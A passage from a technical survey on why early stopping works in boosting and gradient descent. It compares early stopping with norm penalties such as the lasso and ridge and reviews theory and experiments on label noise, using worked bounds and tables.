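It also gives a better guarantee on the risk. By the inequality of Paik and colleagues, the optimisation shortfall from a reference of length $B$ is at most $B^2/(2s)$ after a total step size of $s$. Adding the stability term $2s/m$ and choosing the best $s$, which is $B\sqrt m/2$, bounds the excess risk by $2B/\sqrt m$. For $B = 5$ and 10,000 examples, stopping at $s = 250$ gives an excess risk of at most 0.1, while the general norm bound gives 0.36 at its best stopping time. Stopping when the loss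 reaches that of the reference lowers the norm bound to about 0.2, but in practice nobody knows that loss.

The theorem requires bounded gradients, which the squared and exponential losses don't have unless something else bounds the weights. For nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks, Hardt and colleagues prove a weaker bound for step sizes that shrink like $1/t$. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the approach to updates that carry over part of the previous step.

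### Can stability replace capacity for greedy boosting?

Stability does cover kernel boosting, which never selects a single base learner. If $K(x,x)\le1$, the logistic loss again has $G = 1$, and the gap is at most $2s/m$ even though the VC dimension is infinite.

For ordinary boosting, the proof breaks down at the choice of the base learner. If two trees are almost equally good, replacing one example can change which of them boosting picks. With step sizes capped at 0.1, the two ensembles can then differ by up to 0.2 in 1-norm after one round, and later rounds may widen the difference. For gradient descent with the same step size and 10,000 examples, the difference after one step would be at most 0.00002.

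One could instead treat every base learner's output as a feature and run gradient descent on all the weights, but $G$ then grows with the size of the class. With 1,000 base learners that output $\pm1$, each input has length $\sqrt{1000}$, so $G^2$ is 1,000 and the bound is 1,000 times as large as it would be with $G = 1$ and the same total step size.

In the example with fully grown trees, greedy boosting has a gap of $0.278\beta$ at every sample size, so no bound of the form "a constant times the total step size divided by $m$" can hold for every base class. A stability theorem for greedy boosting must therefore assume something about the base learner.

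Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, which dates from 2002, explain why uniform stability is too strong an assumption. Suppose a learner outputs only $\pm1$ and changing one training example changes its loss by less than 1 on every input. Then its outputs can't change at all. Since any sample can be turned into any other by changing one example at a time, the learner must return the same classifier for every sample. Kutin and Niyogi propose a weaker condition, which allows large changes on rare samples and involves only the loss on the training examples and the replacement. In a 2001 technical report, they show that AdaBoost is stable if its base learner is, and that the resulting bounds hold even when the base class has infinite VC dimension.

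This moves the question to the base learner, where finite VC dimension can matter again. In *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Rubinstein and Simma (2010) recall Kutin and Niyogi's result that a learner that picks the member of a class with the lowest training error has a weak form of stability under every distribution if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. For a finite class with a single best member, the stability improves exponentially with the sample size, but ties between members can make it improve much more slowly. Boosting tends to produce ties. With small steps, it adds weight to the best base learner until another is equally good, then alternates between them. These ties may do little harm, because a base learner that loses in one round can win in the next, but proving that would require analyzing the whole run rather than a single choice.

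### What would decide it

For step-capped boosting, what matters is how quickly $R_m(S)$ vanishes, and the kernel example shows that it can vanish even when the VC dimension is infinite. It is less clear whether either measure describes the trees that boosting software grows. The software's quick heuristic reaches only some of the trees in the class, so bounds like those in the table may greatly overstate its ability to fit noise.

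One can measure the tree-growing program's ability to fit noise by giving it random labels on the real inputs and recording how well its trees match them. Repeating this for several tree sizes and sample sizes would show how fast the program's own version of $R_m(S)$ shrinks as $m$ grows. A second test would replace one training example, retrain, and compare the losses of the two ensembles at each total step size. If the difference grew in proportion to the total step size and shrank like $1/m$ for small trees but not for fully grown ones, a stability theorem with a condition on tree size would be worth looking for. If the difference grew much faster than the total step size, capacity bounds would remain the better explanation for greedy boosting.

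## Is stopping equivalent to penalising the norm?

If early stopping works by keeping the norm of the weights small, a direct limit on the norm should work at least as well. For boosting, the natural counterpart of stopping is a limit on the 1-norm. For gradient descent, it is ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared Euclidean norm of the weights to the empirical risk.

### Setting the norm directly

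Zhang and Yu control the 1-norm indirectly, through the step sizes, whereas Lugosi and Vayatis (2004), in *On the Bayes-Risk Consistency of Regularized Boosting Methods*, bound it in advance. For each sample size $m$ they choose a radius $\beta_m$ and minimise the empirical risk over all ensembles of 1-norm at most $\beta_m$, by any method and with no limit on the number of rounds. If the base class has finite VC dimension and a rich enough span, the classification error converges to the Bayes error with probability 1 when $\beta_m \to \infty$ and $\gamma(\beta_m)\,\beta_m\sqrt{\ln m/m} \to 0$. Apart from the logarithm, this is the growth condition in Zhang and Yu's theorem.

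With one-split trees on a line, each tree jumps by 2 at its threshold, so an ensemble of 1-norm $\beta$ can rise and fall by at most $2\beta$ in total. A small limit on $\beta$ keeps the function nearly flat, while a large one lets it swing back and forth to fit noisy labels.

Minimising the loss over a ball of fixed radius gives a much better guarantee than stopping early, because it leaves no optimisation shortfall. For the logistic loss, 10,000 examples and a reference of norm 5, the best bound for stopped boosting was 0.68, including 0.387 of initial shortfall that training had not yet removed. Minimising over the ball of radius 5 leaves only a complexity term of 0.10 and a comparison gap of 0.06. If the norm of the reference is known, the rate improves from $m^{-1/4}$ to $m^{-1/2}$. These are upper bounds, though, and stopped boosting may do better than its own.

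In practice nobody knows the right radius. Lugosi and Vayatis therefore also analyse a version that tries a sequence of radii and adds a penalty to the empirical risk, roughly

$$4\,\gamma(\beta)\,\beta\,\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(4m+2)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the base class. This version is still consistent, and its risk exceeds that of the best radius by at most about twice the penalty. The constants are too large for real use, though. With one-split trees on ten features, 10,000 examples and a loss of slope 1, the penalty is 0.45 per unit of norm, while the loss of the zero function is 1. Lugosi and Vayatis say that the constants would need tuning and suggest choosing the radius on held-out data instead, which is also how people usually choose a stopping time.

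Explicit penalties have led to faster proven rates. Blanchard, Lugosi and Vayatis (2003), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Regularized Boosting Classifiers*, show that for a large class of distributions, the classification error approaches the Bayes error faster than $m^{-(d+2)/(4(d+1))}$. This rate is $m^{-1/3}$ for $d = 2$ and stays faster than $m^{-1/4}$ for every $d$. Zhang and Yu's rate of $m^{-1/4}$ is for the logistic risk and gives only about $m^{-1/8}$ for the classification error. Much of this difference probably comes from the 2003 paper's sharper analysis and extra assumptions, so it isn't good evidence that penalising beats stopping.

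Blanchard and colleagues also found that adding a little label noise to the training data may speed up convergence in some cases. *Two oracle inequalities for regularized boosting classifiers* (2009) uses artificial noise in a proof that gives faster rates when the base learners can't represent the target perfectly. A likely reason is that noise makes the best output finite. With clean labels, the logistic loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, but if one label in twenty is flipped, the best output is $\pm 2.94$, which has the same sign and needs a much smaller norm.

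The explicit method takes more computation. Lugosi and Vayatis ran 300 rounds for each radius, so searching 20 radii would take 6,000 rounds, while a single boosting run passes through a whole range of norms. They tested the method with one-split trees on synthetic problems with six features and 100 to 500 examples. The test error was often nearly flat over a wide range of radii but rose in almost all cases when the radius was large, and more label noise made the best radius smaller. In one example, they also plotted the test error of ordinary boosting against the sum of its weights. Boosting reached a norm close to the best radius very quickly, but its steps were too coarse to get near the explicit method's lowest error.

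### When boosting follows the lasso

With the squared loss, minimising the empirical risk under a 1-norm limit is called the lasso. As the limit rises from zero, the solution traces a path from the zero function to the least-squares fit. A simplified form of boosting also traces a path, in each round finding the feature most correlated with the residuals and changing its weight by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. Bradley Efron and colleagues proved in 2004 that, under certain conditions, this path converges to the lasso path as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

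Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, extend the idea to the exponential and logistic losses. They show that boosting approximately, and in some cases exactly, minimises its loss under a 1-norm constraint. They use this to explain why early stopping works, since on this view choosing when to stop is a way of choosing the bound on the norm.

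The paths usually differ, however, and Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007) explain why in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*. At any moment, several features may be tied for the highest correlation with the residuals. The lasso moves their weights in the direction of the least-squares fit of the residuals on those features, which can mean moving a weight back towards zero. Tiny-step boosting uses a least-squares fit in which each weight can only move in the direction given by the sign of its feature's correlation with the residuals. If the lasso never moves a weight back towards zero, the two paths coincide.

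The lasso and boosting can give different solutions with only three features. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated features of unit length, let $x_3$ be a unit-length feature with a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, and let the target be $x_1 + x_2$. The third feature has the highest correlation with the target, so both methods first raise its weight to 0.5. All three features are then equally correlated with the residuals. From there, the lasso raises the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and gradually lowers the weight of $x_3$. Boosting also raises the first two, but it leaves the weight of $x_3$ at 0.5 until the correlation of $x_3$ with the residuals is negative and as large in magnitude as the others.

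| method | weights on $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 1-norm | total step size | squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boosting, tiny steps | 0.64, 0.64, 0.50 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.078 |
| lasso at the same 1-norm | 0.85, 0.85, 0.08 | 1.77 | 2.62 | 0.024 |
| lasso at the same total step size | 0.51, 0.51, 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.77 | 0.253 |

The squared residual starts at 2. For the lasso, the total step size is the sum of the sizes of all increases and decreases in the weights. Both methods end with weights of 1, 1 and 0, a 1-norm of 2 and a total step size of 3.

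The table illustrates a general result of Hastie and colleagues. At every point on its path, the lasso reduces the training loss as fast as possible per unit of 1-norm, while tiny-step boosting reduces it as fast as possible per unit of total step size. Stopping therefore limits the total distance the weights move, and limits the norm only because the norm can't exceed that distance. Hastie and colleagues describe the rule that weights can't decrease as an additional form of regularisation, which makes boosting's paths smoother than the lasso's. With trees, many base learners are highly correlated, so this rule probably matters often.

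For any convex loss with limited curvature, Zhang and Yu's bound on the optimisation shortfall gives a coarser link that doesn't depend on correlations. After a total step size of $s$ in very small steps from zero, the ensemble lies in the ball of radius $s$, so its empirical risk is at least the minimum over that ball. The bound also implies that its risk exceeds that of the best ensemble of norm $s/9$ by at most a tenth of the initial gap. Up to that remaining gap, the empirical risk of stopped boosting therefore lies between those of two norm-limited fits whose radii differ by a factor of nine.

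Futami and Nitanda's variant removes the difference by scaling down the old ensemble in each round. If the old ensemble is multiplied by $1 - \epsilon/\beta$ before each step of size $\epsilon$, the 1-norm stays at or below $\beta$, and with small enough steps boosting ends close to the constrained minimum.

### The basic inequality for gradient descent

For gradient descent, Paik and colleagues link stopping to ridge regression using the inequality that earlier bounded the length of $w_T$. Their proof needs a convex, $L$-smooth empirical risk and a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/L$. Let $z$ be any fixed weight vector.

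1. Expanding the square for one step gives
$$\|w_t - z\|^2 - \|w_{t+1} - z\|^2 = 2\eta\,\nabla\hat Q(w_t)\cdot(w_t - z) - \eta^2\|\nabla\hat Q(w_t)\|^2 .$$
2. By convexity, the first term on the right is at least $2\eta\,[\hat Q(w_t) - \hat Q(z)]$. The step also lowers the empirical risk by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla\hat Q(w_t)\|^2$, which exactly pays for the second term. The right-hand side is therefore at least $2\eta\,[\hat Q(w_{t+1}) - \hat Q(z)]$.
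3. The empirical risk never rises, so we can replace $\hat Q(w_{t+1})$ with the final value $\hat Q(w_T)$. Adding up the $T$ steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last.

Starting from zero and writing $s = \eta T$ for the total step size, the result is

$$\hat Q(w_T) - \hat Q(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2s}\Big(\|z\|^2 - \|w_T - z\|^2\Big).$$

A ridge solution $\hat w$ with penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ satisfies a similar inequality by definition, with $\lambda(\|z\|^2 - \|\hat w\|^2)$ on the right. To bring the two closer, expand the bracket as $2\,z\cdot w_T - \|w_T\|^2$. This is at most $2\|z\|^2 - \frac12\|w_T\|^2$, and since $z$ is arbitrary,

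$$\min_z\Big[\hat Q(z) + \frac{\|z\|^2}{4s}\Big] \;\le\; \hat Q(w_T) + \frac{\|w_T\|^2}{4s} \;\le\; \min_z\Big[\hat Q(z) + \frac{\|z\|^2}{s}\Big].$$

Gradient descent has no penalty in its objective, yet at every step it nearly minimises a ridge objective whose penalty shrinks as training continues. Paik and colleagues call this an envelope. For a loss that can't be negative, the two ends of the envelope differ by at most a factor of four.

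For example, with a single weight and empirical risk $\frac14(w-1)^2$, ten steps of gradient descent with step size 1 reach $w = 0.999$. The middle expression is then 0.0250, between the lower end of 0.0227 and the upper end of 0.0714. The ridge solution at the lower end is $w = 0.909$, so two different solutions can have nearly the same penalised loss.

### Risk bounds and experiments

Paik and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound on the risk for linear, logistic and Poisson regression. They keep the training inputs fixed and measure the risk on fresh labels. Let $\varepsilon$ be the vector of differences between the labels and their expected values. The risk of a weight vector then equals its empirical risk plus a term linear in $\varepsilon$. Adding this term to the basic inequality introduces the distance $\|w_T - z\|$, and the negative term on the right absorbs it, which leaves

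$$\text{risk}(w_T) - \text{risk}(z) \;\le\; \frac{s}{2}\,\Big\|\frac{X^\top\varepsilon}{m}\Big\|^2 + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2s}.$$

The first term grows with training and the second shrinks. For logistic regression with inputs of unit length, the squared length of $X^\top\varepsilon/m$ is at most $1/(4m)$ on average. With 10,000 examples and a reference of length 5, the best total step size is 1,000, which gives an average excess risk of at most 0.025. The same argument for ridge gives a bound twice as large, but the difference comes from the proof technique and probably isn't a real advantage of early stopping. For inputs with $\ell$ features of ordinary size, both bounds are of order $\sqrt{\ell/m}$ up to logarithmic factors. These results don't require the true labels to follow the model, but the best stopping time depends on the length of the reference, which is unknown.

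Their experiments compared gradient descent with ridge for all three kinds of regression, once with 200 examples and 20 features and once with 100 examples and 200 features. They set the noise so that the risk first fell and then rose along the path. The two methods had nearly the same lowest risk in every case, and neither was consistently better. Gradient descent after a total step size $s$ was closest to ridge with a penalty of $\frac{1}{4s}\|w\|^2$, the lower end of the envelope.

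Stopping early is exactly equivalent to penalising in one case. Suppose we have several fixed predictors with empirical risks $q_1, q_2, \dots$ and want to choose one at random, favouring those with low risk. Each step of exponentiated gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the probability of predictor $j$ by $e^{-\eta q_j}$ and rescales. After $T$ steps the probabilities are proportional to their starting values times $e^{-\eta T q_j}$. These probabilities also minimise the average empirical risk plus $1/(\eta T)$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far they have moved from their starting values. So stopping after $T$ steps gives the same answer as penalising with strength $1/(\eta T)$. With other losses the two methods differ, and the bound on their difference grows in proportion to the number of features. In the experiments the difference was far smaller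 than this bound.

### How ridge and gradient descent filter the labels

For the squared loss, we can compare the methods one direction at a time. The empirical risk is half the average squared error, and ridge adds the penalty $\frac{1}{2s}\|w\|^2$, which lies between the two penalties in the envelope. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, ridge fits the fraction $s\lambda/(1+s\lambda)$ of the labels' component, while gradient descent fits $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. The table uses ten steps of size 1.

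| eigenvalue | gradient descent | ridge, penalty $\frac{1}{2s}\|w\|^2$ | ridge, penalty $\frac{1}{4s}\|w\|^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 16.7% |

Gradient descent separates the strong directions from the weak ones more sharply than ridge regression does. No single ridge penalty matches it in every row, but a penalty can be chosen to match any one row exactly. The two methods would therefore trace the same path if all the nonzero eigenvalues were equal.

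Alnur Ali, Zico Kolter and Ryan Tibshirani proved in 2019, as Paik and colleagues recount, that gradient descent with infinitely small steps has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with the matching penalty. The constant comes from comparing the fraction that each method fits in each direction. With $x = s\lambda$, this fraction is $1 - e^{-x}$ for gradient descent and $x/(1+x)$ for ridge. Gradient descent leaves no more signal unfitted than ridge does, because $e^{-x} \le 1/(1+x)$. It fits more noise, but the ratio of the two fractions peaks at 1.2985, near $x = 1.8$. Variance is proportional to the square of the fraction, so gradient descent has at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times the variance of ridge. This holds in every direction, so the bound on the risk holds for every signal.

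When $x$ is small, the filters are almost equal, since both fit about $x$ and differ only by about $x^2/2$. This explains a recent result on learning a sequence of tasks, each starting from the previous task's final weights. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) compares a few gradient steps per task with a ridge penalty on the distance from the previous weights. With the best fixed step size, gradient descent matches the best ridge penalty up to a relative difference that shrinks in proportion to the number of tasks. That step size is small. For 1,000 tasks and features of unit variance, the total step size per task is about 0.0035, leaving out a constant that depends on the noise. Gradient descent also takes less computation, because ridge must fully minimise its objective for every task.

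### Where ridge falls behind

The factor of 1.69 bounds how much worse gradient descent can be than ridge, but not the reverse. Ridge can be much worse when most of the signal lies in strong directions, because it always leaves a share $1/(1+s\lambda)$ of the signal in a direction unfitted, while for gradient descent this share shrinks exponentially.

Yao and colleagues assume that the signal in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $\lambda^r$ times that of a function of limited size. Under this assumption, when $r \le 1$, ridge leaves unfitted a signal of order at most $s^{-r}$, the same as gradient descent. For larger $r$, meaning smoother targets, ridge stops improving as $r$ grows, because it still leaves about $1/s$ in a direction with eigenvalue 1. This limit is called saturation. With $r = 3$ and $s = 100$, ridge can leave 1% of that function's size unfitted, and gradient descent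 at most about 0.0001%.

If nothing is known about the eigenvalues, the noise adds a root-mean-square error of order $\sqrt{s/m}$. Balancing the two errors for $r = 3$ gives an error of order $m^{-3/7}$ for gradient descent and $m^{-1/3}$ for ridge. Halving the error takes about five times as much data with gradient descent and eight times as much with ridge.

Ridge with the right penalty has the lowest possible average error when the true weights have the same typical size in every direction. In that case $\mu_j^2$ is on average proportional to $\lambda_j$, and the best fraction to fit, $\mu_j^2/(\mu_j^2+\sigma^2)$, is exactly the ridge filter for one particular penalty. Paik and colleagues drew the true weights independently from a single range, so their linear regression experiments meet this condition. The close match they found is therefore not evidence about smooth targets, where saturation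 matters.

### Penalising the outputs instead of the weights

We can also change the loss so that boosting can run forever. If we add $0.01 f(x)^2$ to the logistic loss on each example, the best output for a single positive label is 2.82 instead of infinity. The new loss is strongly convex, meaning its curvature never drops below a fixed positive number. It therefore has only one best set of outputs on the training inputs, and boosting with suitable steps converges to it.

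But this doesn't prevent overfitting. In the six-point example, sums of one-split trees can produce any outputs at the six positions, so boosting ends with an output of $\pm2.82$ at each position, where the sign matches the training label. It fits the flipped label, and its error on new examples is 0.278, the same as after three rounds without the penalty.

Boosting without stopping is safe only if something else restricts capacity, such as the base class. Suppose trees can split a single feature only at 99 fixed thresholds, which divide the inputs into 100 cells. With 10,000 evenly spread examples, each cell holds about 100. If one label in six is flipped, the chance that the majority label in a given cell is wrong is below one in a billion. Boosting can then run forever and still predict the more likely label everywhere except perhaps in the cell with the true threshold. If the number of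 cells grows like $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of examples, the method is consistent without stopping. Strong convexity guarantees that a limit exists, and the coarse cells keep it from fitting the noise.

The penalty in XGBoost applies only to the leaf values of the newest tree, so it makes each step smaller but the ensemble can still fit the labels. Suppose we use squared loss, a learning rate of 1 and the default penalty of 1, and an example is alone in its leaf in every tree. Each tree then halves that example's residual, so after ten rounds less than 0.1% of it is left.

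### Equal norms with unequal errors

If the norm were all that mattered, two predictors with the same norm should generalise about equally well. We can test this on the problem with 100 examples and 51 directions, where gradient descent did best after 22 steps. We raise the strong direction's signal from $\mu^2 = 100$ to $\mu^2 = 10{,}000$ and leave everything else unchanged. The next table gives expected values.

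| method | norm of the weights | training error | estimation error | fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, 22 steps | 14.2 | 0.89 | 0.110 | 10.9 |
| ridge with the same norm | 14.2 | 0.74 | 0.206 | 23.2 |
| ridge with the best penalty | 14.3 | 0.71 | 0.204 | 24.8 |

At the same norm, ridge has a lower training error than early stopping because it minimises the empirical risk for its norm. It shrinks the strong component, which accounts for most of the norm, by 2.4%, and this lets it fit 44% of each weak direction, compared with 20% for early stopping. Most of this extra fit is noise, and ridge's estimation error is nearly twice as high.

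The gap between the error on fresh labels and the training error is also about twice as large for ridge, 0.46 against 0.22. A complexity term that depends only on the norm would be the same for both. The number of fitted directions explains the difference, because with the squared loss and fixed inputs the expected gap is exactly $2\sigma^2/m$ times that number.

The norm argument still gives a valid upper bound, even for losses and base classes where no one can count fitted directions. But at a given norm, the order in which an algorithm fits the data can change the error by a factor of two, so even if stopping limits the norm, it may help for another reason.

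## Does noise in the labels make stopping necessary?

If stopping works by keeping noise out of the predictor, a learner that continues until it fits noisy labels should predict worse. In Mease and Wyner's simulations with large trees and several features, AdaBoost fitted every noisy label and still came close to the Bayes error, which casts doubt on this explanation in that setting. Simulations and solvable models allow a closer check, because the experimenter sets the noise and knows the lowest possible error.

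### One input and one-split functions

In Zhang and Yu's simulation, the input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability $p$ of a positive label rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and this triangle repeats a chosen number of times. Every value of $p$ is equally common, so the Bayes error, the average of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, is 0.25 for any number of triangles. Labels near the peaks are almost certain, while those halfway up a slope are equally likely to be positive or negative.

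The earlier fit that was roughly right after 32 rounds and looked random after 1,024 came from this simulation, which has two triangles and 100 examples. With a single input variable, boosting without stopping eventually becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, whose error of $2p(1-p)$ averages 1/3 here. Never stopping therefore adds 0.083 to the classification error, even with unlimited data.

We can also work out how large a norm the problem needs. The best output under the squared loss is $2p-1$, which rises from $-1$ to $1$ and falls back in each triangle, so its total rise and fall is 4 per triangle. Each base learner equals 1 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it, so a weighted sum of them has a 1-norm equal to its total rise and fall plus its absolute value at the right-hand end. The target's norm is therefore 4 times the number of triangles, plus 1. Zhang and Yu use a cruder estimate that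 also grows linearly with the number of triangles.

They tested the effect of this norm with 300 examples and one, three and five triangles. With more triangles, the best stopping point came later, measured by total step size, and the error at that point was higher. Both findings agree with the norm argument.

The same calculation helps explain why the theoretical stopping rule halts earlier than cross-validation. The rule's total step size of about $m^\rho$ also limits the ensemble's norm. The next table gives the sample size at which this limit first reaches the target's norm.

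| triangles | norm of the target | sample size needed, $\rho = 1/4$ | sample size needed, $\rho = 1/6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 625 | 15,625 |
| 2 | 9 | 6,561 | 531,441 |
| 3 | 13 | 28,561 | 4.8 million |
| 5 | 21 | 194,481 | 86 million |

With smaller samples, the stopped ensemble is at best a flattened version of the target. Flattening matters less for classification, because halving a curve's height doesn't change its sign anywhere. This is probably one reason Zhang and Yu saw the effects of sample size and target complexity more clearly in the squared loss than in the classification error.

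Zhang and Yu found that cross-validation did better than either theoretical rule. They also compared it with two ideal rules that use the true distribution, one to choose the round with the lowest classification error and the other the round with the lowest squared loss. With large samples, cross-validation came close to both ideal rules. Its excess error fell roughly as a power of the sample size, while the errors of the two theoretical rules fell more slowly.

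Noise makes stopping necessary in this setting, but by the cell argument, a single input is the worst case for a learner that fits noise.

### Linear predictors with more features than examples

Wu and colleagues prove that stopping helps in a problem with many Gaussian inputs, where the labels follow a logistic model with true weight vector $w^*$. This is the setting described earlier, in which some weight vector fits every noisy training label.

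For the stopped predictor, they use as a reference the vector $w^*_j$, which keeps only the $j$ directions of $w^*$ that carry the most signal. If training stops at the reference's empirical risk, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the excess logistic risk is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\big(1,\; V\,\|w^*_j\|^2\big)\,\ln^2(m/\delta)}{m}} \;+\; \text{variance of the signal left out},$$

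where $V$ is the average squared length of an input. The first term is a norm bound and the second is the price of ignoring the weaker directions. If $j$ grows slowly enough with $m$, both terms vanish. This works even when $w^*$ is infinitely long. Suppose the variance of the $i$-th feature shrinks like $i^{-2}$ and so does the signal it carries. All the weights then have the same size, so their squares add up to infinity, yet the bound shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

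The stopped predictor also gives accurate probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that the excess classification error is at most twice the root-mean-square error of the predicted probabilities, and that this root-mean-square error is at most the square root of half the excess logistic risk. As the logistic risk approaches its minimum, the excess classification error and the error in the probabilities therefore approach zero.

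If training continues forever, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges, and every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. For an input whose true probability is 5/6, the error tends to 1/6 as the prediction approaches 1. One in six new labels at that input will contradict the prediction, on average, and each incurs a loss about as large as the model's output, which keeps growing. Wu and colleagues prove that the logistic risk tends to infinity and that the error in the probabilities stays above a positive constant.

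These failures come from the length of the weights, and rescaling the finished predictor would remove the infinite risk. Classification error doesn't depend on length, so it is a stricter test of whether fitting the noise does harm. Wu and colleagues assume that the signal lies in a few directions and that the number of directions in which the inputs vary is between two constant multiples of $m\ln m$. Every weight vector that fits all the training labels then has an excess classification error of at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{\ln m}$. Leaving out the constant, this bound is 0.33 for 10,000 examples, and halving it takes $10^{16}$ examples. The number of examples the stopped predictor needs grows only as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target excess error.

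This lower bound covers every weight vector that fits the sample, including the shortest one, so the harm comes from fitting the noise and not just from the weight vector being long. But the bound applies to a narrow class of problems. Other researchers have found noisy linear problems in which the maximum-margin predictor, the limit of gradient descent, classifies well. Wu and colleagues say their own results don't contradict this.

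### Images with random labels

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 7,000 CIFAR10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars each randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". They tracked the error on 2,000 new cat and dog images and the share of training cars not yet fitted.

The networks ranged from a model that trains only its output layer on top of fixed random features to residual networks (deep networks with shortcuts between layers). They had about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per example. The fully trainable networks used the squared loss for 1,500 epochs, with no weight penalty. The fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks got worse at classifying cats and dogs as they fitted the last of the random labels. The larger, deeper networks had their lowest test error after fitting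 every random label, and stopping early brought no visible gain.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová checked several other explanations.

- The result also held with the logistic loss, randomly shifted and mirrored images and a decreasing learning rate, for five architectures with about 2.7 million parameters each.
- For one residual network, they varied the share of random labels up to 80%, as well as the sample size and the batch size. The error settled at very different levels, but it did not climb much late in training.
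- In another version, the random labels went to cats and dogs instead of cars, so the network could not set the noise aside by recognising a car. About 700 of the 7,000 labels were then wrong. The deeper networks again did best after fitting them, although some kept a visible gap between their best and final errors.

Noise in a fifth of the labels was not enough to make stopping useful for these networks, but longer runs might behave differently. Although the networks classified every random label correctly, their squared loss was still above zero and mostly falling when training ended. The evidence is also limited to a two-class image problem in which the correct label is almost always clear from the picture.

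### What decides it in a solvable model

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solve a simpler model exactly to see how this can happen. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follows the sign of a fixed linear function of the input, and the rest are coin flips. They train a predictor with a fixed kernel by gradient descent on the squared loss, with infinitely small steps. The numbers of examples and input dimensions grow together in a fixed ratio.

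In this limit, a kernel that depends only on the inner product of two inputs behaves like $\mu_1^2$ times the linear kernel, plus a term that equals $\mu_\star^2$ when an input is compared with itself and zero otherwise. The second term lets the predictor match any label at a training point without changing its output at new points. Apart from its speed and the effect of a random start, training depends only on the ratio $b = \mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$.

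Let $C$ be the matrix of inner products between the training inputs, divided by the number of dimensions. A predictor trained to convergence fits every label, and its coefficients are $(C + bI)^{-1}y$ up to scale. Only the linear part of the kernel affects predictions at a new input, so they are exactly those of linear ridge regression with penalty $b$. The predictor has fitted all the noise, but the second part of the kernel fits much of it without affecting predictions at new inputs.

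Ridge regression has a best penalty. When the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, it is the ratio of noise to signal in the labels. The part of the label that a linear function can explain has variance $a^2$ with $a = (1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and everything else acts as noise. The best penalty is therefore

$$b_c = \frac{1-a^2}{a^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1 .$$

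A kernel with $b$ below $b_c$ ends training with too little shrinkage. The directions it learns last have the most noise relative to their signal, so its test error eventually rises and stopping early helps. If $b$ is at least $b_c$, the kernel already provides enough shrinkage, and test error falls until the model interpolates the training data. The next table shows $b_c$ for several fractions of random labels, and the result for a kernel with $b = 1.89$.

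| share of random labels | threshold $b_c$ | does stopping help when $b = 1.89$? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | no |
| 0.2 | 1.45 | no |
| 0.3 | 2.21 | yes |
| 0.4 | 3.36 | yes |

More noise therefore makes stopping more likely to help, but the noise level at which it starts to help depends on the kernel. That threshold doesn't depend on the ratio of examples to dimensions or on the size of the random starting weights, which affect only how much stopping helps. The gain is small for this kernel, and the contours that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová draw run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

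A kernel that doesn't need early stopping doesn't necessarily predict well. If $b$ is far above $b_c$, the kernel shrinks too much and never reaches the lowest error. Without an added penalty, only a kernel with $b = b_c$ reaches it, and only at the end of training. A kernel with a smaller $b$ can match that error if a ridge penalty makes up the difference, but no stopping time matches it exactly.

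The model may also explain why Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for linear predictors, which have no separate component that can absorb noise. Very many weak features can also absorb noise by spreading it thinly, but their lower bound allows only about $\ln m$ directions per example, which is probably too few.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová assume that the rule the labels follow has no preferred direction, and say that other structure could move the threshold. They found the same contrast on 3,072 real images with a standard kernel, where the test error rose late in training at some kernel widths and hardly rose at others. They don't claim that deep networks learn a representation like the best kernel, and how a network would learn one is an open question.

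### Late harm in shallow networks

Analyses of two-layer networks have found that fitting noise is harmful. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs made of two patches. One contains a fixed signal whose sign gives the true label, and the other contains random noise. Each training label is flipped with a constant probability.

Early in training, the network learns the signal, which all the examples share. The signal and the memorised noise patch push the output in the same direction for a correctly labelled example and in opposite directions for one with a flipped label. At the end of the first stage, the signal is stronger, so the network predicts the true label of every training example, including the flipped ones. As the loss on the correctly labelled examples shrinks, the flipped ones dominate the gradient, and the network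 memorises their noise patches until it fits many of the flipped labels. Han and colleagues prove that stopping after the first stage gives a test error that is exponentially small in the ratio of patch dimension to sample size. Once the training loss has converged, the test error is at least half the smaller flip rate, which is 5% if one label in ten is flipped.

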